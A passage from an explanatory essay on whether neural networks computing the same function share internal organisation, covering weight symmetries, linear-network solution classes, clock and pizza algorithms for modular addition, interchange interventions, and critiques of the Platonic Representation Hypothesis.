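so one unit computes the same function as two quite different ones. Vlačić and Bölcskei proved that there are activation functions as close to ρ as desired for which no such coincidences exist. With any of these, two networks without duplicated units compute the same function only if they are the same network up to reordering. But suppose that such an activation function is always within 0.001 of ρ. The one-unit and two-unit networks above then compute different functions whose values never differ by more than 0.002. The function determines the form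 in principle, but anyone who measures the outputs less precisely than that can't tell which network produced them.

### Spare units

Sussmann's theorem excludes reducible networks, which have far more than 48 equivalents. Suppose we add a fourth unit to an irreducible network with three. If the new unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weight and bias can take any values without changing the function. Alternatively, the new unit can duplicate an existing one, and the two can have any outgoing weights that add up to the original. If the original weight was 1, they could be 0.5 and 0.5, or 100 and −99.

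Farrugia-Roberts proved that any two equivalents of a reducible network are connected by a path of straight segments in weight space along which the function does not change. If at least half of the units are spare, seven segments are enough. A spare unit can also take over the role of a working unit. First, the spare unit's incoming weight and bias change to match those of the working unit, which does not affect the output because the spare unit's outgoing weight is still zero. Then the outgoing weight shifts gradually from the working unit to the copy, and finally the old unit's incoming weight and bias go to zero.

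A network with randomly chosen weights has zero probability of being exactly reducible. Farrugia-Roberts argues that reducible networks may still matter, because training does not choose weights at random and may favour functions that need few units.

### Cancelling hinges

ReLU networks have further equivalents because ReLU is made of straight pieces. Two ReLU units can add up to a straight line, as in ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. This gives another way to compute the absolute value:

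|x| = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(−x − 1) − 1 + 2ReLU(−x).

The first two units add up to x + 1, subtracting 1 leaves x, and the last unit corrects the result for negative inputs. Unlike network B in the first section, this network is correct for every x. Its first two units have hinges at x = −1, where |x| has no corner, and the two hinges cancel. We could move both hinges to any other point and adjust the biases to match, and they would still cancel. This gives infinitely many networks that compute |x|, and reordering or rescaling the units of one can't produce another. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, calls such equivalences hidden symmetries.

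The network for |x| has one more unit than it needs, but hidden symmetries don't require a spare unit. The ramp ρ has two corners, so it needs two ReLU units, and there are at least two ways to build it:

ρ(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) + ReLU(−x).

At x = 2, the first network's hidden units have activities of 2 and 1. The second network's hidden units are both at zero, so its output comes from the bias alone. This works because ReLU(z) equals z + ReLU(−z). Reversing the sign of a unit's input therefore leaves a linear term behind, and here the terms from the two units cancel. According to *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026), the symmetries of ReLU networks with one hidden layer have been completely classified. Almost all of these networks have only the reordering and rescaling symmetries. In the exceptions, some of the units combine into a linear function.

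With more layers, the function can contain a lot of information about the network. Each ReLU unit switches on at a boundary in the space of inputs, and the function usually has a crease there. The boundaries of units in the first hidden layer are straight. Those of later units bend where they cross the boundary of an earlier one, so the creases show which of the two units comes first. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, used this geometry to study every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer. They proved that each has a whole region of weight space in which the function determines the weights up to reordering and rescaling. The set of functions that such an architecture can compute therefore has one dimension per weight, minus one per hidden unit because of rescaling. For ten inputs, two hidden layers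 of 20 units and one output, that is 661 − 40 = 621 dimensions.

Grillo and Montúfar also found regions in which the function does not determine the weights even though no unit is redundant. A network with one input shows how this can happen. Let p = ReLU(x) and n = ReLU(−x) be the first hidden layer, and let the output be

ReLU(p − wn − 1) − ReLU(n − 1).

For any w ≥ 0, the function equals x − 1 above 1, x + 1 below −1, and 0 in between. The weight w has no effect because p is zero whenever n is positive, so the unit that receives wn is already off. Each layer still needs both of its units, since the function has a slope at both ends and is unbounded in both directions. Changing w doesn't even change the hidden activity, so recording the network on any set of inputs would not reveal its value.

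### The same linear map through different hidden layers

Networks without an activation function have a much larger set of symmetries, and they are simple enough to analyse completely. A linear network with one hidden layer first multiplies the input by a matrix W₁, which gives the hidden activity, and then by a matrix W₂. Here are two such networks with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs:

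| | Hidden units | Outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network C | h₁ = x₁, h₂ = x₂ | y₁ = h₁, y₂ = h₂ |
| Network D | h₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₂ = x₂ | y₁ = h₁ − h₂, y₂ = h₂ |

In matrix form, C has W₁ = W₂ = I, while D has W₁ = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] and W₂ = [[1, −1], [0, 1]]. Both return their input unchanged. In C, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have hidden representations (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular, so the cosine of the angle between them is 0. In D, the representations are (1, 0) and (1, 1), with a cosine of about 0.71. If we replace the off-diagonal 1 and −1 in D with 10 and −10, the cosine rises to about 0.995, but the output stays the same. More generally, any invertible matrix Q gives an equivalent network with weights QW₁ and W₂Q⁻¹.

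C tolerates errors in its weights better than D because its squared weights sum to 4, while D's sum to 6. If we add independent random noise with standard deviation s to every weight, the expected squared error, averaged over the two inputs above, is s² times the sum of squared weights, plus 4s⁴. For s = 0.1, that is 0.0404 in C and 0.0604 in D. In the version of D with 10 and −10, the squared weights sum to 204 and the error is about 2.04.

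No network with two hidden units that computes this function has a smaller sum of squares than C. If W₂W₁ = I, then

‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² = 4 + ‖W₁ − W₂ᵀ‖²,

where ‖ ‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries and ᵀ exchanges its rows and columns. The minimum of 4 therefore requires W₂ = W₁ᵀ, which means that W₁ is a rotation or a reflection. Rotations and reflections preserve angles, so every network that reaches the minimum has a cosine of 0. What an individual unit encodes is still open. If W₁ rotates by 45 degrees, both hidden units respond to both inputs.

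*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) proves a general version of this. Its linear networks learn which properties belong to which items, for example that a canary can fly. The paper compares hidden layers using the similarity matrix, which contains the dot product of the hidden representations for every pair of items. Among all the networks that compute a given map, those with the smallest sum of squared weights have the same similarity matrix. The proof is the one above with more dimensions, since these networks can differ only by a rotation or reflection of the hidden layer.

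Saxe and colleagues trained two pairs of networks, each with 32 hidden units, on four items with seven properties. All four networks learned the same map. One pair started from very small weights, which leads to nearly minimal final weights. Individual hidden units responded differently in these two networks, but the hidden layers' similarity matrices were almost identical. In the pair that started from large weights, the similarity matrices differed too. When the weights are minimal and the items' input vectors are perpendicular and of unit length, the similarity matrix of the outputs is the square of that of the hidden layer.

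Neuroscientists have found that similarity matrices from the brains of different people resemble each other, and that even those from people and monkeys do. Saxe and colleagues speculate that these brains may all be close to an optimal solution of this kind.

### Four classes of solution

Braun and colleagues described every solution of a linear network with one hidden layer, for any training data, as long as the hidden layer is at least as wide as the input or the output. They distinguished input directions that are relevant to the target, directions that vary in the training data but are irrelevant to the target, and directions that never occur in training. A solution can encode irrelevant directions in its hidden layer if the output weights cancel them. For example, if the target is x₁, the hidden units can be x₁ + 5x₂ and x₂, with output weights 1 and −5. The hidden layer then mostly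 encodes x₂, even though the output doesn't depend on it.

They distinguish four classes of solution, all with the lowest possible training error:

- General linear solutions are all the solutions, without further conditions.
- Least-squares solutions have the smallest overall map W₂W₁, measured by the sum of its squared entries.
- Minimum-representation-norm solutions have the smallest sum of squared hidden activities on the training data and squared output weights.
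- Minimum-weight-norm solutions have the smallest sum of squared weights.

Braun and colleagues illustrate the classes with a network that has two inputs, one hidden unit and one output, trained on a single example with input (2, 0) and target 4. Let u and v be the weights from the two inputs to the hidden unit, and let a be the output weight. Every solution satisfies 2ua = 4. The second input is zero, so the example doesn't constrain v.

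| Class | Weights | Squared hidden activity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General linear | ua = 2, any v | any positive number |
| Least-squares | ua = 2, v = 0 | any positive number |
| Minimum representation norm | u = 1, a = 2, any v | 4 |
| Minimum weight norm | u = a = √2, v = 0 | 8 |

In the last two rows, u and a can also both be negative. With only one example, the similarity matrix is a single number, the squared hidden activity. It can be almost anything in the first two classes, but the training data determine it in the last two. Braun and colleagues proved that the same holds for any training data. They call a hidden representation task-specific if the training data fix its similarity matrix, and task-agnostic if the matrix depends on which solution one picks.

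The classes also differ in which inputs their members must agree on. All least-squares solutions, including the minimum-weight-norm ones, compute the same map for every input. So two networks can compute the same function and still have very different similarity matrices. General linear and minimum-representation-norm solutions need only agree on the training data. In the example, a network with v = 5 and a = 2 gives 10 for the input (0, 1), while every least-squares solution gives 0.

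A larger task shows how much freedom the task-agnostic classes have. The network receives a random vector for each of 16 items and must output the item's place in a hierarchy. A pea, for instance, is alive, a plant and a vegetable. Braun and colleagues found a network that solves this task with hidden representations that form the outline of an elephant when plotted together. The similarity matrix of these representations has a clear structure unrelated to the hierarchy. In the minimum-representation-norm solutions, items that are close in the hierarchy have similar representations. The minimum-weight-norm solutions mix the hierarchy with the similarities between the random input vectors.

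### Test error and noise

Braun and colleagues proved that task-specific representations don't in themselves lower test error. They looked for the solutions of the first task that have the lowest error on a second set of examples, and found that this error depends only on the overall map W₂W₁. Any way of dividing that map between the two layers gives the same error, including ways that produce task-agnostic representations.

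Noise in the inputs gives a similar result. It raises the expected loss by an amount proportional to the sum of squared entries of W₂W₁. This favours least-squares solutions over other general linear ones, because least-squares solutions don't respond to input directions that never occurred in training, but it doesn't favour one least-squares solution over another. Nonlinear networks that compute the same outputs for all inputs also can't differ in test error or in the effect of input noise, since both depend only on the outputs. Good generalisation is therefore no evidence for a particular hidden layer unless something else, such as the training method, connects the two.

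Weight noise can reveal differences between functionally equivalent networks, as it did for C and D, because it disturbs each layer separately. Braun and colleagues scaled the noise in each layer so that hidden activities and output weights count equally. They proved that the solutions with the lowest expected loss under this noise are exactly the minimum-representation-norm solutions, which are task-specific. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, these are also the minimum-weight-norm solutions.

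We have reason to expect similar hidden representations in systems that must work with unreliable weights, as brains do, or whose training favours small weights. Braun and colleagues call this an inductive bias rather than a general principle. They don't assume any training method, so their theorems don't show which class a trained network ends up in.

### When similarity measures mislead

When two networks, or a network and a brain, have similar hidden representations, researchers often infer that they process information in the same way. Braun and colleagues tested two standard methods for comparing representations on small linear networks with six inputs, 16 hidden units, two outputs and four training examples. They repeatedly changed the weights at random within a class of solutions and compared hidden layers along the way, both between networks that computed the same function and between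 networks that computed different ones.

Linear predictivity measures how well a linear formula can predict one network's hidden activity from another's. It depended mainly on the class of solution and only slightly on whether the networks computed the same function. Task-agnostic networks predicted others well even when the functions differed, while task-specific networks predicted task-agnostic ones badly even when the functions were the same. This is because, with four examples and two outputs, the activity of a task-specific hidden layer spans at most two dimensions, but that of a task-agnostic one can span four. Four dimensions are enough to predict any pattern across four examples, and two are not.

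Representational similarity analysis compares networks' similarity matrices, usually by correlation. The correlation between task-agnostic networks changed unpredictably as their weights drifted, whether or not the networks computed the same function. It stayed constant between networks in the same task-specific class. But a minimum-representation-norm network and a minimum-weight-norm network with the same function did not correlate perfectly, because each class has its own similarity matrix. The method is therefore reliable only if we already know which kind of solution the networks have, and nobody knows this for brains.

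The same simulations bear on a puzzle in neuroscience, which is how the brain's response to a stimulus can drift over time while behaviour stays the same. At the start of the walk, Braun and colleagues fitted a linear decoder, a formula that computes the answer from the hidden layer. The decoder soon failed as the hidden layer changed, but the network's output stayed correct because the output weights had changed along with the hidden layer.

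### Elephants in a digit classifier

Braun and colleagues also trained a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden ReLU units on the handwritten digits of MNIST. After training from small weights, its similarity matrix was task-specific, with a visible block for each digit. They then changed the weights so that the hidden activities for 1,024 training images, displayed together, formed a picture of two elephants. They allowed only changes that left the network's classification of every training image the same.

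The elephant network is not strictly functionally equivalent to the original. Its ten outputs could change as long as the same one stayed largest, since only that determines the classification, and the constraint didn't cover images outside the training set. The experiment shows how much freedom the hidden layer has when only the training classifications have to stay the same.

Braun and colleagues changed networks in four ways that leave the output on the training data exactly the same. They rescaled units, added "nuisance" units with random incoming weights and no outgoing weight, duplicated units and halved the outgoing weights, or changed the input weights in directions that the training images never use. The first three changes preserve the output for every input. Such changes were enough to make the similarity matrix task-agnostic.

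They applied each change to networks trained from eight random starting points and then added noise. The results matched the linear theory:

| Change | Noise in the inputs | Noise in the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rescaled units | no extra harm | more sensitive |
| Nuisance units | no extra harm | more sensitive |
| Duplicated units | no extra harm | more sensitive, but less than the other two |
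| Unused input directions | more sensitive | no extra harm |

Duplicated units did better because the noise in the two copies partly averages out. Without noise, none of the changes increased the test error.

Deleting the nuisance units, merging the duplicates and undoing the rescaling would recover the original network, with the same circuits. These exact changes therefore show that a similarity matrix can change a great deal while the algorithm stays the same, which is a problem for the measure. The parity networks are better evidence that the algorithm itself can differ, because such simplifications cannot turn a network that counts the ones into one that keeps a running parity.

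## Do networks trained on the same task end up organised alike?

Braun and colleagues made their elephants by altering a network after training, and people designed most of the other equivalent networks above by hand. Training might produce only a few of the possible forms of organisation, or just one. Researchers have studied this most closely for modular addition. The network receives two whole numbers a and b between 0 and P − 1 and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by P. With P = 12 this is the arithmetic of a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2.

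### From memorising to adding

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on this task with P = 113. A transformer turns each input symbol into a list of numbers called its embedding. Attention heads then copy information from one position in the input to another, and an ordinary hidden layer processes the result. This network had one layer, with four heads and 512 hidden ReLU units. It had 113 outputs, one for each possible answer, and its answer was the one with the largest output.

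The training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all the training pairs right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when it rose to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported this kind of delayed generalisation, known as grokking, in 2022.

Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights how the trained network adds. It places the numbers on a circle, with a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/P and the whole number k is called the frequency. The embedding contains the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). The network then adds the two angles by using the identities

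cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

For each candidate answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 if c is right and smaller otherwise.

Take P = 7, a = 5 and b = 4, so the right answer is 2. With k = 1, the number 5 is at (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 is at (−0.90, −0.43). The identities turn these into (−0.22, 0.97), which is the point for 2. The candidates then get these outputs:

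| Frequency | c = 2 | c = 1 or 3 | c = 0 or 4 | c = 5 or 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k = 1 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 |
| Sum | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 |

Either frequency alone is enough to pick the right answer, but using both raises its lead over the next-best candidate from 0.38 to 1.60. The lead matters more when P is large. With P = 113 and k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and the two candidates next to it score 0.998. The network of Nanda and colleagues used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Adding these with equal weights gives the right answer a score of 5 and the candidates next to it about −2.

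Interventions support this account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. In each of 433 of the 512 hidden units, a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance.

Knowing the frequencies also let Nanda and colleagues follow the algorithm during training. They measured how well the network performed with only the five frequencies, and how well it performed on the training pairs without them. In the first 1,400 passes the network memorised the training pairs and made no use of the five. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400 it relied on them more and more, shifting from something like a lookup table to an algorithm. The usual measurements of performance did not show this shift, because the loss hardly changed on either the training pairs or the others. The memorised answers mostly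 disappeared between passes 9,400 and 14,000, and accuracy on the other pairs jumped only then.

### Clocks and pizzas

A network whose attention weights don't depend on the input has to add differently. The identities above need products such as cos(wa)cos(wb), which attention can compute by multiplying embeddings by input-dependent weights. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one ordinary transformer with P = 59 and another with constant attention, which can only add the two embeddings before the hidden layer. They concluded that the first network used the algorithm of Nanda and colleagues, which they named the Clock, and the second used a new one, the Pizza.

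The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 5 and 7 lies in the direction of 6, and the midpoint of 11 and 1 lies in the direction of 12. Both pairs add up to 12, and their midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. There is one such line for each answer, so the network only has to find which line the midpoint is on. Absolute values are enough for this because they treat opposite sides of the centre alike, and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value, as network A did in the first section. If t is the angle of the midpoint, the angle of the answer is 2t, and |cos t| − |sin t| is always within 0.17 of cos 2t.

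The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 3 and 9 is the centre itself, but so are the midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8, which have different sums. This weakness shows in the outputs:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor shrinks as the two points move apart and reaches zero when they are opposite. Using several frequencies mostly solves this problem, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of their pizza network, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% when they kept three.

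The extra factor can also be used to tell the algorithms apart, because the output for the right answer depends on a − b in a pizza network but not in a clock network. Zhong and colleagues divided the typical spread of this output among pairs with the same a − b by its spread among all pairs, and got 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the other. A second test compares how the output responds to small changes in each of the two embeddings. A network that uses only their sum must respond identically to both, and the cosine similarity of the responses was 99% with constant attention and 33% without.

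The first of these tests uses only the networks' outputs. A clock network and a pizza network can give the same answer to every input but with different margins, so they are not functionally equivalent in the strict sense.

Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly arranged the numbers in clean circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Others arranged them along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left these for later work.

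### One algorithm or several?

Two papers from 2025, with several authors in common, dispute that clocks and pizzas are different algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the more factual case. They studied all the hidden units with the same frequency as a group. Before the ReLU, each unit's value is close to

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

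where the shifts φ and ψ vary from unit to unit. If φ = ψ in every unit, the group's activity depends only on the sum of the two points on the circle. Plotted for all pairs, it fills a disc, as the midpoints in the Pizza algorithm do. If the shifts are independent, the activity keeps the two points separate and forms a torus. Neither case gives the single ring of summed angles that the Clock algorithm would produce at this stage.

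In hundreds of trained networks, the two shifts were nearly equal with ordinary attention, as they were with constant attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also downloaded the original clock network of Zhong and colleagues and found a disc there, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variance in a frequency group. Only an architecture that received the two embeddings side by side, instead of adding or mixing them first, formed a torus. Because a disc is a flattened torus, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count both as the same family of solutions.

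The other, more abstract argument comes from McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), who compare the networks' method to the Chinese remainder theorem in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. A number between 0 and 90 is determined by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If these are 3 and 10, for example, the number must be 10. Each remainder leaves a set of candidates, and the two sets have one member in common. The networks narrow down the answer in a similar but approximate way. Each hidden unit is active for a range of neighbouring positions on its circle, and the ranges on several circles together single out one answer. The researchers proved that a number of random frequencies proportional to log P is enough to separate the right answer from the rest, and they found that the number of frequencies in trained networks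 grows roughly like log P.

Any two correct networks share an algorithm if the description is abstract enough, since they all "add and take the remainder". The proposal of McCracken and colleagues is more specific, because it excludes lookup tables and predicts how many frequencies a network will use. But they acknowledge that it allows very different circuits, and the differences in margin that Zhong and colleagues measured are real whatever we call the algorithm. The theorem about discs and tori also assumes hidden units of the form above, so it may not cover every network that lacks clean circles.

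The networks differ in their features because each uses its own small set of frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the selection to a "lottery ticket mechanism", in which the random starting weights favour some frequencies and training amplifies them. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found that recurrent networks also learn to use a few frequencies. So there is good evidence that networks with different architectures learn similar algorithms for modular addition, built from different features.

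### What steers the outcome

The size of the starting weights affects how far the hidden layer moves during training. We can calculate this for a network with two inputs, two hidden units and no activation function, trained to output x₁. Suppose that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, that the hidden units start as s(x₁ + x₂) and s(x₁ − x₂), and that the output weights start at zero. The units then change in step. They become px₁ + sx₂ and px₁ − sx₂, with the same output weight v, so the output is 2pvx₁ and training must bring pv to ½. If the gradient steps are very small, p² − v² stays at its starting value of s², because p and v each change at a rate proportional to the other. Solving the two equations gives the final weights:

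| Starting scale s | Final hidden units | Final output weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10.0001x₁ ± 10x₂ | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.71x₁ ± 0.1x₂ | 0.70 |

Both networks output x₁ for every input. With large initial weights, the hidden layer has hardly changed and encodes the irrelevant x₂ as strongly as x₁. With small initial weights, x₁ accounts for 98% of the variance in the hidden layer. Researchers call the first case lazy training and the second feature learning. Lazy training amounts to fitting output weights to fixed random features, so two lazily trained networks keep their initial differences. This is why the networks Saxe and colleagues trained from large weights learned the same map but had different similarity matrices.

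Weight decay can undo a lazy start. In the example, the x₂ terms cancel in the output, so a small penalty on the weights slowly removes them while the output barely changes. The hidden layer then approaches the minimum-weight-norm solution of the previous section. Nanda and colleagues think weight decay has a similar effect in modular addition, because the algorithm their networks learn needs smaller weights than memorising the answers does. Their networks took much longer to grok with less weight decay, and did not grok without weight decay or other regularisation.

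The amount of data matters too. When Nanda and colleagues supplied enough training pairs, the delay disappeared and the loss fell on training and unseen pairs together. A likely reason is that memorising more pairs takes larger weights, whereas the algorithm can handle any number of pairs with the same weights.

Zhong and colleagues trained networks that mixed constant and ordinary attention. The results of their two tests changed sharply at a certain proportion of ordinary attention, which was higher in wider networks. Architecture also affects the number of features. Without a trainable embedding, a network with one hidden layer uses every available frequency (29 for P = 59). McCracken and colleagues found that adding a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number to a few.

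### Where the answer is

Networks with the same architecture, training data and training method usually still differ in their starting weights and the order of their training examples, because both are set at random. He and colleagues compared networks that differ only in these ways, as part of their work on how many interventions it takes to establish a claim about a network's mechanism. They used a test called an interchange intervention to count the components that carry the answer.

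The test runs a network on two inputs, a base and a donor. It then replaces the activity of chosen components in the base run with their activity in the donor run. If these components carry the answer, the network should continue as if it had been given the donor input.

The 30 recurrent parity networks from the first section have six hidden units each. Suppose the base starts with 110, the donor starts with 100, and both continue with 010. After the base network reads 110, the intervention replaces the activity of some of its hidden units with the donor's activity. The network then reads 010. The intervention succeeds if the network reports "even", the correct answer for 100010, and fails if it reports "odd", the correct answer for 110010. There are 512 combinations of beginnings and continuations. Replacing no units succeeds in about half of them because the two beginnings often have the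 same parity.

He and his colleagues looked for the smallest set of units with a success rate above 90%. This set contained two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one, although all 30 networks had 100% accuracy.

They applied the same test to the attention heads of Pythia-160m, a language model with 144 heads and ten available training runs with different random seeds. The task was to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, for example "Anna and Tom sat down to lunch, and Tom passed the salt to". The right continuation is Anna. In the donor sentence Anna passes the salt, so the right continuation is Tom. At the last word, the researchers replaced the chosen heads' outputs with those from the donor sentence, and they counted a success if the model then rated Tom as more likely than Anna.

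| Heads in the smallest sufficient set | Training runs |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 5 (smallest set found) | 1 |

The ten runs had accuracies between 91% and 99%. A set that succeeds 89.9% of the time misses the 90% threshold, so a tiny change in the network can alter the counts. But the differences between runs are much larger than that. The best single head was enough on 99.4% of the prompts in one run and on 23.6% in another.

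The number also changes within a run. He and colleagues followed one run from step 20,000 to the end of training at step 143,000. Accuracy stayed between 94% and 100%, but the success rate of the best single head fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. The smallest sufficient set of heads they found changed size twelve times, ranging from one head to five. So a description of where this network represents the answer may be out of date a few thousand steps later, even if accuracy has barely changed.

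Some sets of runs vary less. Five models with the architecture of GPT-2 small, an early language model, also differed only in their random seeds. In each, the smallest sufficient set contained two heads, and exactly one pair was sufficient.

The test locates the answer at the end of the sentence but doesn't show the steps that led to it. All ten Pythia runs could use the same algorithm, such as finding the repeated name and preferring the other one, whether the result is concentrated in one head or spread over several. The difference that He and colleagues found is therefore in where the components are, which is compatible with the networks sharing an algorithm, as McCracken and colleagues propose for modular addition.

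### The case for convergence

Researchers who expect networks to become alike mostly compare hidden-layer activity in much larger networks trained on images and text. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that networks trained on different data with different objectives are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". They argue that a photograph and its caption both come from the same world, so a network that models either kind of data well should capture the same underlying structure.

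Huh and colleagues compared networks by their nearest neighbours. For each input, they listed the k other inputs with the most similar hidden representations in each network. The score is the fraction of neighbours that the two lists share, averaged over all inputs. The same method can compare a vision model with a language model, using the neighbours of each photograph in one and the neighbours of its caption in the other.

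Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar neighbours. Language models that predicted text better also agreed more with vision models, even though they had learned from text alone. Better vision models likewise agreed more with language models.

Researchers also compare networks by stitching, which connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple trained map. If the combined network works well, the later layers can use what the early layers encode, which similarity of activity alone doesn't show. Huh and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi, who stitched together vision networks trained on different sets of images. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) applied the method to models that predict how an environment will change. A simple map preserved planning performance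 for several pairs of good models, though the architecture set limits. But the trained map can undo differences between networks, such as the one between networks C and D in the previous section, so successful stitching doesn't imply that the distances between representations are the same in both networks.

Huh and colleagues argue that networks converge partly because fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, so networks that can do more should have fewer ways to differ. This is plausible for the information a network needs, but functionally equivalent networks perform equally well on any number of tasks. The argument therefore also needs an inductive bias, such as a preference for small weights, that selects similar networks among them.

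### What the similarity scores measure

Large networks can also look similar because of how researchers calculate the similarity scores. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two such effects in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*.

Wide layers can make two networks look more alike than they are. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular score, compares the similarity matrices of two networks as a whole. If we replace both hidden representations with independent random numbers, linear CKA is about d/(n + d) rather than zero, where n is the number of inputs and d is the number of units in each network. With 1,024 inputs and 1,024 units, the score would be about 0.5. Real hidden units are correlated with each other, which reduces the effect, but wider networks still score higher by chance. The nearest-neighbour score hardly has this problem. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs,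 its chance level is 10/1,023, or about 1%, for any width.

The other effect comes from depth, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the deeper networks have more chances to score high by luck.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling the captions among the photographs and redoing the whole calculation each time, including the search for the best layers. They counted only the amount by which a real score exceeded nearly all the shuffled ones. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this correction reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that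 is sensitive to short distances showed no agreement after the correction. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are.

Huh and colleagues used the nearest-neighbour score in their main experiments, so their results still hold. The criticism does weaken much of the support for the stronger interpretation, that networks share a common geometry. *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?*, an article from Brbić's university, EPFL, presents the findings as evidence against convergence on a single universal representation. The paper itself is more careful, describing its view as a refinement of the original hypothesis and reporting little evidence for global convergence after the correction.

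*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. The nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. The paper therefore introduces a global score that ignores distances. It uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs, and counts the links that two networks' trees share. After the same correction, agreement still generally rose with model size. When the lengths of the links also had to match, agreement weakened and the trend flattened, both for the trees and for nearest neighbours.

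This suggests that the distinction between relations and distances matters more than the one between local and global structure. However, the local and global scores overlap. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree, so some of the global agreement must come from local agreement.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that statistical similarity can't settle what a representation is about, a philosophical objection that applies to all of these scores. If a pattern of activity occurs for cats and also for foxes at dusk, its content could be "cat", with occasional errors, or "cat or fox at dusk". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Finding the same pattern in two networks doesn't show which content is right. The paper suggests looking at how a network uses the representation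 in a task, which is also what separates Baker and colleagues' strictest sense of "represent" from the others.

Two networks can also run the same algorithm without sharing neighbours. In the example with P = 7, the nearest neighbours of 0 are 1 and 6 on the circle with k = 1, but 3 and 4 on the circle with k = 2. Two networks that each use one of these frequencies run the same algorithm but have no neighbours in common. Doubling every number modulo 7 changes the labels but preserves all the sums, so neither circle suits the task better than the other. Photographs and captions don't seem to have this kind of symmetry. Most useful ways of describing the world make a cat more similar to a dog than to a bridge, which may be why large networks agree on neighbours while small networks trained on modular addition need not.

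## Does training find an organised solution when one is known to exist?

For most tasks, nobody knows what a well-organised network would look like, so a messy trained network might only reflect a messy task. To tell whether the mess comes from the task or from training, we need a task for which somebody has found an organised solution by a method other than that training. A website called Picbreeder supplied several such tasks.

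### Breeding pictures

Picbreeder, a website that Jimmy Secretan, Kenneth Stanley and colleagues presented in 2008, let visitors breed pictures. It showed 15 pictures at a time. The visitor chose one or more as parents, and the site produced the next generation by mutating the parents and crossing them if there were several. Visitors could publish a picture they liked, and others could continue from it. The site set no target, so someone working on an egg might notice that one of its offspring looked like a teapot and pursue the teapot instead. Most possible pictures are shapeless blobs, but visitors found thousands of interesting ones, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

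Each picture comes from its own small neural network, of a type Stanley named a compositional pattern-producing network. The inputs are a pixel's coordinates x and y, both between −1 and 1, its distance from the centre, and a constant. The outputs are the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every pixel gives the picture.

A picture of this kind shows the network's whole input-output function on the square, in colour, whereas an image generator's output shows only one of its countless possible responses. Each hidden unit also has one activity for each pixel, so we can draw its activity as a picture too and see how the network builds up its output unit by unit. We can't draw the function of a network with hundreds of inputs this way.

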